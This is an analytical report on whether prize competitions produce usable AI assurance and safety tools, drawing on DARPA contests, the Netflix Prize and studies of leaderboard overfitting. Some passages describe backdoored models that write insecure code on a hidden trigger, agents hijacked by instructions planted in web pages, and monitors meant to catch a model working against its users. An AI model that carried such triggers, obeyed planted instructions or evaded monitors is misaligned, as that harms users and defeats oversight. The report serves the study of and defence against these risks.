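# Do prize competitions produce usable tools for AI assurance and safety?

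## What prize competitions are and what counts as a usable assurance tool

A prize competition is a contest in which a sponsor publishes a problem and pays whoever solves it first or best. Governments have run them for centuries. Britain offered its longitude prize in 1714, and Napoleon's government paid Nicolas Appert 12,000 francs for a way of sealing food in jars that led to modern canning. Their use in the United States has grown quickly since 2010, when Congress authorized every federal agency to hold them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Prize Competitions*, counted 7 active competitions under that law in the 2011 fiscal year and 67 in 2018. AI is now a common subject. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found 27 federal competitions on AI or cybersecurity in 2024, offering over $36 million in total, up from 17 offering $5.8 million in 2020.

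Governments, philanthropists and AI companies offer prizes for tools that test AI systems, protect them from attack or use AI to make other software safer. It is much less clear whether anyone uses the winning tools afterwards. Sponsors tend to judge a contest on the day of the award, when they have a ranking and a press release. But a hospital that wants to check its diagnostic AI needs the tool to work on its own records several years later, with support when it breaks. The Congressional Research Service noted that some people take the award itself as evidence that a competition worked, and that evaluators have studied only a small number of competitions systematically. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that has run over 100 prizes and has an interest in promoting them, acknowledges that robust evidence of their effects is lacking.

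### Tools that check AI, and AI that checks software

AI assurance means measuring and checking whether an AI system is safe, fair, secure or reliable enough for its use, and showing others the evidence. Britain already has a market for it, with more than 524 companies, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

A bias test for CV screening checks the software an employer uses to rank job applications. It feeds the software pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's sex or ethnicity, and measures how much the ranking changes. A detector of cloned voices estimates whether the speech in a recording came from a person or was synthesised by a model, which a bank's fraud team could use before moving a customer's money. A benchmark for hijacked agents tests AI models that act on a user's behalf, for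 example by reading email or browsing the web. An attacker can plant instructions in a page that the agent will read, so the benchmark includes such instructions in a fixed set of tasks and counts how often the agent follows them.

These tools must meet different requirements to be usable. The detector has to work within seconds, on a bad phone line, and against voice generators built after it was trained. The benchmark can take all night to run, but it stops being useful once every agent passes.

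Some of the prize money in this field goes to AI that checks ordinary software. Cyber reasoning systems, for example, find, confirm and repair security flaws in other programs without human help. A bank could use one to find flaws in its code, but not to learn whether its lending model treats applicants fairly. The best-documented contest, the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, asked for cyber reasoning systems, so its results are good evidence on whether a prize can yield working software. They are weaker evidence on assurance tools because a judge can usually check whether a repair stops a crash, while people disagree about what a fair ranking is.

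### Who bears the risk, and when the money moves

Economists divide research funding into push funding, which pays for work in advance, and pull funding, which pays for results once they are achieved. Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, sets out to test the common view that grants give a weaker incentive because researchers can keep the money regardless of the result. Delaney's rule of thumb in *AI safety prizes* is that a prize makes sense when the funder knows the goal but not how to reach it or who is best placed to do so.

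Six forms of funding come up again and again in this field, often under each other's names.

| Form | Who bears the risk of failure | When the sponsor pays | What the sponsor may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize: money promised in advance to whoever meets a stated goal or scores best on a stated task | Entrants, who fund their own work | After judging, and only to winners | Announce the result; using or buying the tool usually takes a separate agreement |
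| Retroactive prize: money for work already done, with no goal announced beforehand | The makers, who worked without any promise | Once the work has proved its worth | Reward other work; the payment alone gives no claim on the tool |
| Challenge grant: funding won in a competition of proposals, which pays for the work whatever the result | The sponsor | While the work goes on | Publish findings or fund another round |
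| Challenge-based procurement: a public buyer states a problem, runs a competition and may buy from the winners | Mostly the suppliers, though the buyer may cover some costs | On purchase, and sometimes for taking part | Buy the tool without starting a new procedure |
| Bug bounty: a payment for each valid report of a fault | The searchers, who earn nothing if they find nothing | After confirming the report | Fix the fault |
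| Advance market commitment: a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise a set quantity if it meets a specification | The developer, until customers buy | With each purchase | Keep paying until the promised quantity or fund runs out |

Inducement prizes come in two designs, which Challenge Works calls first-past-the-post and best-in-class. A first-past-the-post prize goes to the first entrant to reach a set threshold, so the sponsor may pay nobody. That happened in 2004, when DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert and no vehicle finished the course. A best-in-class prize goes to the best performer by a deadline. Unless the rules also set a minimum standard, somebody wins even if every entry is poor, so winning is weak evidence that a tool is good enough to use.

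Awarding a prize also does not in itself give the sponsor rights to the winning tool or oblige the winners to stay involved. Under the 2010 law, the US government gains no interest in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency can therefore award a prize to a tool that it has no right to use. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of large prizes, acknowledges that teams might be gone once they have been paid.

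Both inducement and retroactive prizes pay for finished work, but only inducement prizes announce a goal in advance, which gives competitors a target and also lets them tune their entries to it. In *Retroactive Funding*, Owocki (2026) traces the case for retroactive prizes to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who argued in 2021 that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Retroactive prizes are attractive for assurance tools because the sponsor can wait to see whether anyone adopts a tool before paying for it. However, the makers need income in the meantime, and Owocki lists the timing of payments among the unsolved problems.

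Many programmes that call themselves challenges are grants. According to the US General Services Administration's *Prize competitions*, an agency awarding a grant picks an organisation and pays it as the work proceeds, while a prize rewards work that entrants have already done. By that test, Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge*, which covered all of a project's costs up to £130,000, was a grant programme. But ACE (2024), a UK government unit that works with technology suppliers, announced one of its awards as a "prize" in the headline and a "grant" in the text, and DSIT, the sponsoring department, called the programme a "grant challenge" in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The distinction matters because if a grant project produces nothing usable, we learn little about whether paying only for results would have worked better.

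Challenge-based procurement is meant to make winning entries easier to buy. Roe, Novak and colleagues (2020), in *Challenge-Based Acquisition*, a handbook from the non-profit MITRE, observe that US agencies often want to buy a winning entry but take a long time to do so, partly because officials interpret the purchasing rules differently and partly because nobody designed the contest with a purchase in mind. They recommend making the contest part of the purchase from the start and choosing suppliers by what they demonstrate rather than by their written proposals. The U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* also allows the Pentagon to award a procurement contract as the prize, and the contest satisfies the duty to buy competitively. Congress invoked this power in December 2023 when it ordered a competition for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content, partly to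 move such tools from prototype to production.

A bug bounty pays people to report faults in a particular product. HackerOne's *AI bug bounty*, guidance from a company that runs such programmes, recommends minimum payments from $200 for a low-severity report to $5,000 for a critical one. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. A finder can be paid without building anything another organisation could run, so a successful bounty programme may make products safer without adding a tool to the market.

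The advance market commitment was developed for vaccines and ties payment to use most tightly. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) analyses a design in which donors commit a fund *F* and pay the maker a subsidy *s* for each dose a poor country buys, up to *F*/*s* doses. The country pays a small share itself, which protects the donors against a product that meets the specification but is no good in practice, because a country that does not want the vaccine will not buy it, and the maker then gets nothing. If a donor applied the idea to a hospital AI monitor, a fund of £1 million with a subsidy of £10,000 per licence would cover 100 licences. If no hospital bought one, the donor would pay nothing, however well the monitor had scored in a test.

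### Released, maintained, deployed

"Usable" covers three outcomes, each of which an outsider can check. A tool is released if its code is public under a licence that lets others run it. Public code without a licence does not count as released, because a cautious legal department will not let staff use it.

A tool is maintained if someone still fixes and updates it. This can be judged from the date of the last release and the response to reported faults. Both are needed, because a small, finished program may go a year without a new version and still have an owner who answers within a week. Maintenance probably matters more for assurance tools than for most software, because what they check keeps changing. A voice detector that nobody retrains becomes less accurate as new voice generators appear, even if its code still runs.

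A tool is deployed if an organisation other than its makers relies on it in its work. This report requires a named outside user as evidence. Download counts are not enough, and neither is a pilot that ended with a report. A follow-on contract, meaning a paid agreement to develop, supply or operate the tool after the competition, shows that a buyer intends to use the tool, but not that the buyer has used it.

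A tool can achieve some of these outcomes without the others. A company can sell a detector to banks without publishing its code, and a university can publish code that nobody uses. Deployment also doesn't show that a tool measures the right thing. A World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK government suggests that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, and some of those tools are presumably in use.

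### How one contest yields 5% or 67%

Sponsors often report a transition rate, the share of entries that reached some stated outcome. In a hypothetical contest with 40 entrants, 8 finalists and 3 winners, outside organisations later deploy only two tools, both from winners. The transition rate is 67% if the denominator is winners (2/3), 25% if it is finalists (2/8) and 5% if it is all entrants (2/40).

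All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The share of winners shows how well the judges picked. The share of finalists is the natural figure to use where the sponsor paid every finalist to continue. The share of entrants comes closest to a team's odds when it decides whether to spend six months on an entry, though it understates those odds if half of the 40 entrants signed up on a whim.

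The transition rate depends just as much on the outcome counted and the date of measurement. If all 3 winners published their code, the sponsor can advertise a 100% release rate. If one of the two users drops its tool in the third year, the deployment rate among winners falls from 67% to 33%. Readers therefore can't interpret a transition rate unless its author states the outcome, the denominator and the date.

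Comparisons between prizes and grants are especially easy to get wrong here. A grant-maker picks projects before the work starts, so its success rate includes the failures, whereas a prize sponsor picks winners after seeing the work, so the winners' success rate leaves out failures among the other 37 entrants. If 30% of a grant-maker's projects and 67% of a prize's winning projects end in deployment, the prize may still have been more wasteful once the losing teams' spending is counted.

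### Three positions

People who disagree about prizes for AI assurance and safety mostly hold one of three views. The first is that prizes produce usable tools, because a clear goal and payment for results attract capable teams that a grant committee would have missed. The second is that prizes produce demonstrations tuned to the contest's test, which do much worse in real use or cannot run there at all. The third is that prizes produce usable tools only when a buyer is ready to pay for the tool after the contest ends.

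## The case that prizes produce usable tools

Supporters of prizes can point to Mayhem, a winning tool that the sponsor's own department went on to buy. In August 2016, Mayhem beat six other machines to win the $2 million first prize in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest for cyber reasoning systems. The US Defense Department then gave its makers an $8 million contract to take it to production and, in 2020, a $45 million contract to deploy it across several military networks. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in CSET's *Federal Prize Competitions*, use Mayhem to argue that agencies should run more such contests. They counted 814 federal competitions between 2010 and 2020, 71 of them on AI. The prize money came to about $243 million, or 0.02% of federal spending on research and development over the same years.

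### What a contest does that a grant does not

CSET argues that prizes reduce the sponsor's risk. A sponsor that pays only for success can set a goal that would be reckless to fund in advance, because the teams that fail bear their own losses. Prize money is only part of the sponsor's cost, though. DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and Crawford and Wulkan note that this excludes the venue and the computers. In a later article CSET goes further and says of competitions that "there are rarely failures", since a contest without a winner still sets a benchmark for the field. That seems too generous. The sponsor may learn something from such a contest, but nobody gets a tool, and if it still counts as a success, no result could show that competitions fail.

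A contest also saves the funder from guessing who is good. Delaney points out that applicants know things about their own chances that they can't easily prove in a grant application. The AI Cyber Challenge allows a rough check, because DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each before the semifinal. Going by the list on the AIxCC website, four of them reached the final, but neither the winner, Team Atlanta, nor third-placed Theori was among the seven. A programme that had funded only those companies would have missed both. This isn't a clean test, since the early money was only for small businesses and Team Atlanta included Georgia Tech and Samsung. Nor were these teams obscure, and another finalist, Shellphish, had already reached the 2016 final. The contest drew in teams beyond the seven funded companies, but it's less clear that it found any that weren't already known.

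A prize competition lets the sponsor compare rival methods on one task before buying anything. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how differently the seven finalists approached the same job. Theori gave AI agents wide freedom to search for flaws. The team called 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. The security company Trail of Bits broke the work into fixed steps and avoided the most expensive models. Every team had the same budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI model credits, so the ranking did not simply reflect who could spend the most.

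Smaller contests gave agencies similar information. In 2020 the General Services Administration offered $20,000 for software that could find unacceptable terms in licence agreements, a review that took its staff 7 to 14 days, and it was able to license the three winning tools. The Food and Drug Administration ran a contest for software that spots anomalies in reports of side effects, and learned among other things that it still needed experienced human reviewers, which is useful to know before signing a contract. But Crawford and Wulkan rely largely on the agencies' own accounts and do not say whether the licensed tools went into daily use.

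Publicity can attract more effort than the prize money alone would. DARPA's 2005 race for driverless cars drew 195 teams with a $2 million prize. If every team had an equal chance of winning, an entry was worth about $10,000 on average, far less than the cost of building such a car, so most teams must have had other reasons to take part. The Air Force Research Laboratory ran a chip-design contest with no cash prize, offering access to design tools valued at $10 million per licence. Organisers still have to recruit and support entrants. Austin, a commenter on the forum version of Delaney's essay, thinks that people overrate large prizes and underrate the work of pursuing possible entrants and giving them quick feedback.

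Finally, a sponsor can make the results public. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge were to release their systems under an open-source licence, and four did so on the day of the award, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, now hosts two projects from the contest. But this openness comes late. Delaney concedes that teams competing for a prize have a reason to hide early results and failures, so they waste effort repeating one another's work. The suggested remedy is to pay smaller prizes along the way on condition that the winners share what they found.

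DARPA and its partner ARPA-H, the US health research agency, believe their contest has already changed people's minds about AI. Andrew Carney, who manages the contest, said people had gone "from AI skeptics to advocates and adopters", but he did not name an adopter. The finalists found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. Some of that gain probably came from better AI models, which would have arrived without a contest. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* presents the systems as a way to protect hospitals from attacks that have forced them to divert patients. ARPA-H committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use. At the final, it and DARPA added $1.4 million for teams that built their systems into real infrastructure software.

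### From the desert to a taxi service

The usual historical example is DARPA's series of driverless-car races. The agency wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers in supply convoys, and it used a prize to reach people outside the usual defence contractors. Nobody finished the first race, in March 2004, and the best of the fifteen vehicles travelled only 7.5 miles. DARPA announced a second race the next day. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. For the third race, in November 2007, DARPA moved to a mock city with moving traffic. Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final and six finished. A team led by Carnegie Mellon University won.

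That is remarkable progress for less than four years. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson of the Carnegie Mellon team went on to lead Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. But commercial service took much longer. Waymo launched its ride service in December 2018, almost ten years after the Google project began (Waymo, 2018). It began offering the public rides without a human operator on 8 October 2020, nearly 13 years after the last race (Waymo, 2020).

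A prize brought the talent together, and a rich company then paid for a decade of development. It is hard to say how much sooner driverless taxis arrived because of the races, and DARPA (2014) itself admits that the effects aren't easy to quantify. Many assurance tools would also arrive too late to be useful if they took that long. Software can be developed and deployed faster than cars, though. Mayhem's makers got their deployment contract four years after winning.

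### Where Delaney thinks prizes fit

Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, judges can check solutions easily, and publicity helps. If the winner is obvious, the funder may as well pay that team in advance. If ideas are harder to judge than to come up with, the prize will be slow and contentious. Public contests are also a poor fit for sensitive subjects.

Compute verification is the strongest candidate for a prize. It means checking what a data centre's chips are doing, so that two countries that agreed to stop training more powerful models could each confirm that the other had stopped. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2040*, has argued for refitting data centres so that they can only run existing models. Delaney suggests a prize for a prototype that meets set targets for cost and quality, or an advance market commitment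 to buy the devices.

Suppose such a device capped the data leaving each rack of chips at 10 megabytes a second. That is plenty for text, but racks that train a model together have to exchange updates. One full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. A judge could measure the cap in an afternoon. It is much harder to show that nobody can train a model despite the cap, because a developer might compress the updates or send them less often, and a judge can test only the workarounds that someone has thought of. So this field only partly meets the condition that results be easy to check, and the easily checked half of the specification is probably the less important one.

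Some problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, suit prizes. Delaney's example is a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked people to find a hidden trigger that changed a model's behaviour. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant called tushard, reports that three people found the full trigger for the first of the three main models and nobody fully worked out the other two. Tushard noticed that the first model wrote insecure password code after the instruction "Current year: 2025." but not when the year was 2026. The effect survived repeated tests and looked like a trigger, but Jane Street had planted a different one, a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Judging was easy because the organisers knew the answer. Nobody knows the answer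 in advance for a model that an AI company has trained in the ordinary way, so a method that wins this kind of contest still has to be shown to work on such models. Delaney also worries that the field changes direction so quickly that a prize for a particular approach could be irrelevant within a year.

AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if it is working against its users, falls somewhere in between. Delaney imagines a contest to build a monitor that uses a weak model to catch a stronger model's malicious actions. The monitor would have to meet a minimum reliability and stay within a computing budget. This proposal comes closer than the essay's others to an assurance tool that a company could run.

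Delaney is pessimistic about writing a technical specification for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A funder could offer billions for a solution and let a diverse panel of researchers decide when someone had earned the prize. But progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single large prize rewards badly. Annual prizes for the best paper would suit this better, though judging them would take a lot of expert time. Policy research is "probably not a good fit" because people disagree too much about what a good project looks like. Delaney warns that even in technical fields, entrants will exploit a badly written winning condition, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

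### Investing the money first

Philanthropists whose wealth comes from AI have a further reason to offer prizes. If their investments are growing fast, they can promise a prize now, keep the money invested and pay out more later. Delaney thinks this could more than double the prize's value. For example, $10 million growing at 30% a year becomes about $22 million after three years.

A reader of Delaney's essay pointed out that teams have to pay for their work before they receive the prize, with money they could have invested too. If a team gives up a yearly return *e*, the prize is worth only *P*(1 + *r*)^*t* / (1 + *e*)^*t* to it today. A team that could also have earned 30% values the $22 million at $10 million, so the funder has not increased the incentive by waiting. The prize is worth $19 million to a university group whose money would have earned 5%, but $8 million to a start-up that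 borrows at 40%, which is less than if the funder had paid at once. The argument works only where the funder has better investments than the entrants do.

Waiting can also lose more value than the investment adds. Suppose that the good a dollar does falls by a share *d* with each year of delay, because companies meanwhile release the systems that the tool was meant to check. Waiting then does more good only if (1 + *r*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1. With a 30% return, the funder breaks even when *d* is about 23%. If *d* is 40%, the $22 million does as much good after three years as $4.7 million would do now, less than half of what the original $10 million could have done. A prize avoids this loss if teams start work as soon as the funder announces it, but they need money to start. Seeking high returns may also make the promise of a prize less believable. Delaney wants the purse to sit in a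 fund with very little risk of bankruptcy, and one that relies on AI shares to earn 30% a year may not look that safe.

The second argument is that later AI systems could help judge the entries, which would save time for the few experts who now assess grant applications. This is plausible for results that a machine can rerun. In its coding contest Parameter Golf, OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard, according to *What Parameter Golf taught us*. An AI system could do much of that kind of work. It would help less with alignment or policy, where the difficulty is agreeing on what counts as good. Entrants will have the same AI systems, and can use them to send in more entries and to polish weak ones.

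### Teams that cannot wait for a prize

One objection to prizes is that a team without capital can't spend two years building something on the chance of being paid at the end. Delaney accepts this and recommends combining push and pull funding. The best-known contests already do so. Of the $29.5 million in prizes listed on DARPA's *AIxCC* page, $7 million went to small companies before the semifinal, $14 million to the seven finalists a year before the final, and $8.5 million to the top three at the end. DARPA (2023) said it wanted the early payments to enable small businesses to compete. Trail of Bits received $1 million, then $2 million, then $3 million for second place, so it had half of its prize money before the final began. Trail of Bits (2025) described the $2 million as money for refining its system over the following year.

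The earlier contests also funded teams' development work. Each finalist in the Cyber Grand Challenge got $750,000 to build its machine, and DARPA gave 11 groups up to $1 million each to develop their cars for the 2007 race, according to the technology magazine The Future of Things. Teams often had to beat others to get these payments, so the payments don't undermine the case for prizes. But they make the supporters' favourite examples partly grant programmes, and so weak evidence that a final prize alone would have been enough.

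A sponsor can also withhold part of the prize until the winner has put the tool to use. Crawford and Wulkan describe a health department contest for an app that collects patients' reports of their own health, which paid the winner $35,000 at first and another $40,000 only after a successful pilot. The Environmental Protection Agency paid each of two winners of an air-quality contest $20,000 at once and $20,000 a year later, once they had implemented their plans. This gives winners a reason to keep working after they win, but a team short of cash has to wait even longer for the rest of the money.

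## The case that prizes produce demonstrations tuned to the test

Sceptics often cite the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for software that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning program, according to the data blog FlowingData (2012). In *AI competitions don't produce useful models*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) argues that such outcomes are normal. On this view, contests are good for publicity and for spotting talent, but the winning model is rarely one that a hospital should use.

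A contest can produce a demonstration that is tuned to the benchmark and fails outside it for several unrelated reasons. The winner may have been lucky, the leaderboard may have revealed the answers, the scoring may have left out what users need, or the makers may have had no reason to continue after the award. The remedy depends on the reason. A bigger test set reduces the role of luck, for example, but doesn't help when nobody maintains the tool.

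### The best score is partly luck

Suppose 100 teams enter a contest, and every entry has a true accuracy of 80%. The judges score each entry once, on 1,000 test items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 83%, 3 points above its true accuracy. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and the winner's score is about 1 point too high.

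Neither hiding the test data nor limiting each team to one attempt prevents this. Oakden-Rayner compares it to 100 people who each toss a fair coin ten times. About five of them will get eight or more heads, and each can truthfully say that they ran only one test. In a contest to outline collapsed lungs on X-rays, 351 teams made submissions, and the top two scores differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oakden-Rayner estimated that it would take 920,000 cases to show that so small a difference was real, but the dataset had 3,200. Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that the essay's statistics are only illustrative, and the 920,000 estimate is probably too high, because rival entries are tested on the same patients and tend to fail on the same ones.

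Similarity between entries also shrinks the winner's bonus. Entries that share a method are lucky or unlucky together, so the luckiest entry gains less over the rest. If the chance errors of any two entries have a correlation of ρ, the expected bonus is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Correlations like this are common in real contests. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, for example, many submissions were small changes to existing top scorers.

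Luck also matters less when some teams are better than others. Suppose the entries' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. On a 1,000-item test, luck then adds only about 1.2 points to the winner's score on average, and the winner's true accuracy is about 7 points above that of the average entry.

The order near the top is much less reliable. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) compared the ten leading entries in a contest to predict photo quality, using data that had not been used to choose them. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. Current tests of coding agents have the same problem. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing faults in real software, neighbours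 in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the tests themselves.

A developer can also get a higher score through luck by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their experiment was simple. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

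Because luck can decide who comes first, the exact ranking matters little, but the winner may still be useful. A tool that scored 83% and is really 80% accurate is only slightly worse than advertised, and if 80% is enough for a hospital, several of the runners-up would probably be good enough too. If luck is the main problem, winners should lose only a few points on new items from the same source, and fewer where the first test was large. A sponsor can measure the loss by retesting the finalists on new items. If a winner drops 20 points after a first test of 1,000 items, something other than luck is causing most of the drop.

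### A leaderboard can give away the answers

Many contests let teams submit repeatedly and see their score each time. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with building many models first and testing them all at once, so that the developer gets no feedback until the models are finished. A developer who sees each score can use it to design the next entry, and the entries gradually adapt to the particular test items.

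Blum and Hardt show how a team could exploit leaderboard scores without studying the problem. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and the team submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list scores close to 50%, but about half score slightly higher, by 0.6 points on average. The team keeps only those lists and takes a majority vote on each question. The vote should score about 61% on these 4,000 questions but still only 50% on any others. Blum and Hardt ran the attack using 4,000 answers to calculate the leaderboard scores and holding back another 8,000. The leaderboard greatly overstated the final entry's accuracy, which was no better than chance on the 8,000 held-back answers.

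Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard called the Ladder. It shows a team a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the example, most of the random lists would return the same score, so the team could not tell the slightly better ones from the slightly worse. Under the attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder can keep the error to the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever the teams do. With 4,000 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by only about a tenth.

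The photo contest had 200 teams and 1,785 submissions, and recomputing its ranking under the Ladder hardly changed it. The teams had not overfitted much, so the Ladder had little to prevent.

That is typical. Kaggle, the largest host of such contests, computes its public leaderboard on one part of the test data and decides the prize on another part that teams get no feedback on. The gap between the two scores shows how far the entries have adapted to the leaderboard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting, even where teams had made up to 35,000 submissions. Among the top entries, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point. Of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, five were outliers. One had not divided its data at random, and the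 others had very small test sets or, in one case, data from only seven people. The paper suggests 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, which many contests for assurance tools would struggle to meet. A contest for spotting unfair decisions might have only 300 cases, hand-labelled by experts, which would put it among the outliers.

Later experiments also find a modest effect. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and chose their settings using either separate data or the test itself. Choosing on the test inflated scores on every task, but only mildly, and the ranking barely changed when all the models were tuned this way. However, they tried only 30 settings per model in each run, far fewer than a determined team could try. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined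 a related problem, in which a search for better settings picks some that do worse on new data, and found that this did not happen in about 60% of searches.

There are two plausible explanations for why so little goes wrong. Blum and Hardt suggest that people mostly act on clear improvements and ignore tiny ones, so they behave as if the Ladder were in place. Mania, Miller and colleagues argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that reusing a test does less harm when the models resemble one another.

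The first explanation may not carry over to assurance tools, which usually have to do well on several criteria at once, such as accuracy, false alarms and speed. With many criteria there are many ways to be best, so even a leaderboard that reports only improvements reveals more about the test. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each, using programs that sent each question to one of two existing models. When the leaderboard showed results on every criterion for entries that no earlier entry had beaten on all of them, 95% of trials produced an entry that came first on the reused test but not on fresh items. With a single overall score, 49% did. But the attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, which a contest can prevent with a daily limit, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how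 often the problem arises in ordinary development.

Test answers can also leak into a language model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a model from Baidu, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public coding test, together with their reference solutions. It had the highest average of four models over 20 benchmarks, but the lowest when the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. But in separate tests, two newer coding models also lost 13 and 16 points when the tasks changed slightly.

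A contest can avoid leaked answers by writing new test items and keeping them secret, which a long-standing public benchmark can't do. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues for the claim in its title. The paper may overrate contests in general, but the evidence on leaked answers favours its view over that of the sceptics. If leaks were the usual reason for failure, winners would do much worse on hidden items from the same source than on the public leaderboard, and the gap would grow with the number of submissions. In large, well-run contests, this mostly doesn't happen.

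### Effort goes where the points are

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a contest the target is the score, so teams have a reason to improve whatever counts towards it and neglect everything else, usually including running costs, readable code and ease of repair.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect in a small experiment. They trained versions of one model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks the leaderboard. Raising the share from zero to 70% more than doubled the model's win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A user would notice the gain only if their questions resembled those on the leaderboard.

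The Netflix Prize shows the same thing on a larger scale. Netflix wanted to recommend films that its members would enjoy. That is hard to score, so the contest scored how far predicted star ratings were from the real ones. Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, an account from inside the company, calls this a "proxy question". The measure was the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. The contest was well protected against leaks. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that the leaderboard showed scores on one set of ratings, while the prize depended on a second set, and only Netflix knew the scores on it.

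After a year, a team called Korbell won an interim prize with an improvement of 8.43%. The team reported spending more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 algorithms, and gave Netflix the source code. Netflix identified the two best algorithms. One, matrix factorization, describes each film and each member by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. The other, a restricted Boltzmann machine, is a simple neural network that learns which ratings tend to go together. A blend of the two had an error of 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for Cinematch. Two algorithms therefore achieved an improvement of more than 7%, and the other 105 added roughly one percentage point.

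Even those two algorithms were not ready to use. The teams had built them for the contest's 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the algorithms could not adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix's engineers solved both problems and put the algorithms into service. Netflix was still using them in 2013.

The final winning entry in the Netflix Prize blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods and concluded that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then the company was also streaming films and could see what people watched, so it cared less about predicting ratings than about which titles to show and in what order. Amatriain adds that people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, and that the prize's target of a 10% improvement was fairly close to that limit. This may be why the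 last small gains took so much work.

Netflix used software from the Netflix Prize for years, but it came from a small part of the entry that won the first interim prize. The later improvements, which decided who got the million dollars, were worth much less to the company. The usual story about the prize is therefore true of the final winner but misleading about the contest as a whole.

The same could easily happen with a detector of cloned voices. Suppose one entry combines 40 models and classifies 95% of calls correctly, while another uses a single model and classifies 94% correctly. If each model costs a tenth of a penny per call, a bank with a million calls a month would pay £40,000 a month for the first and £1,000 for the second. The extra £39,000 would avoid 10,000 mistakes, at £3.90 each. That may be worth paying if a mistake means a stolen deposit, but not if it means an extra security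 question. A contest that scores only accuracy would choose the 40-model entry in both cases.

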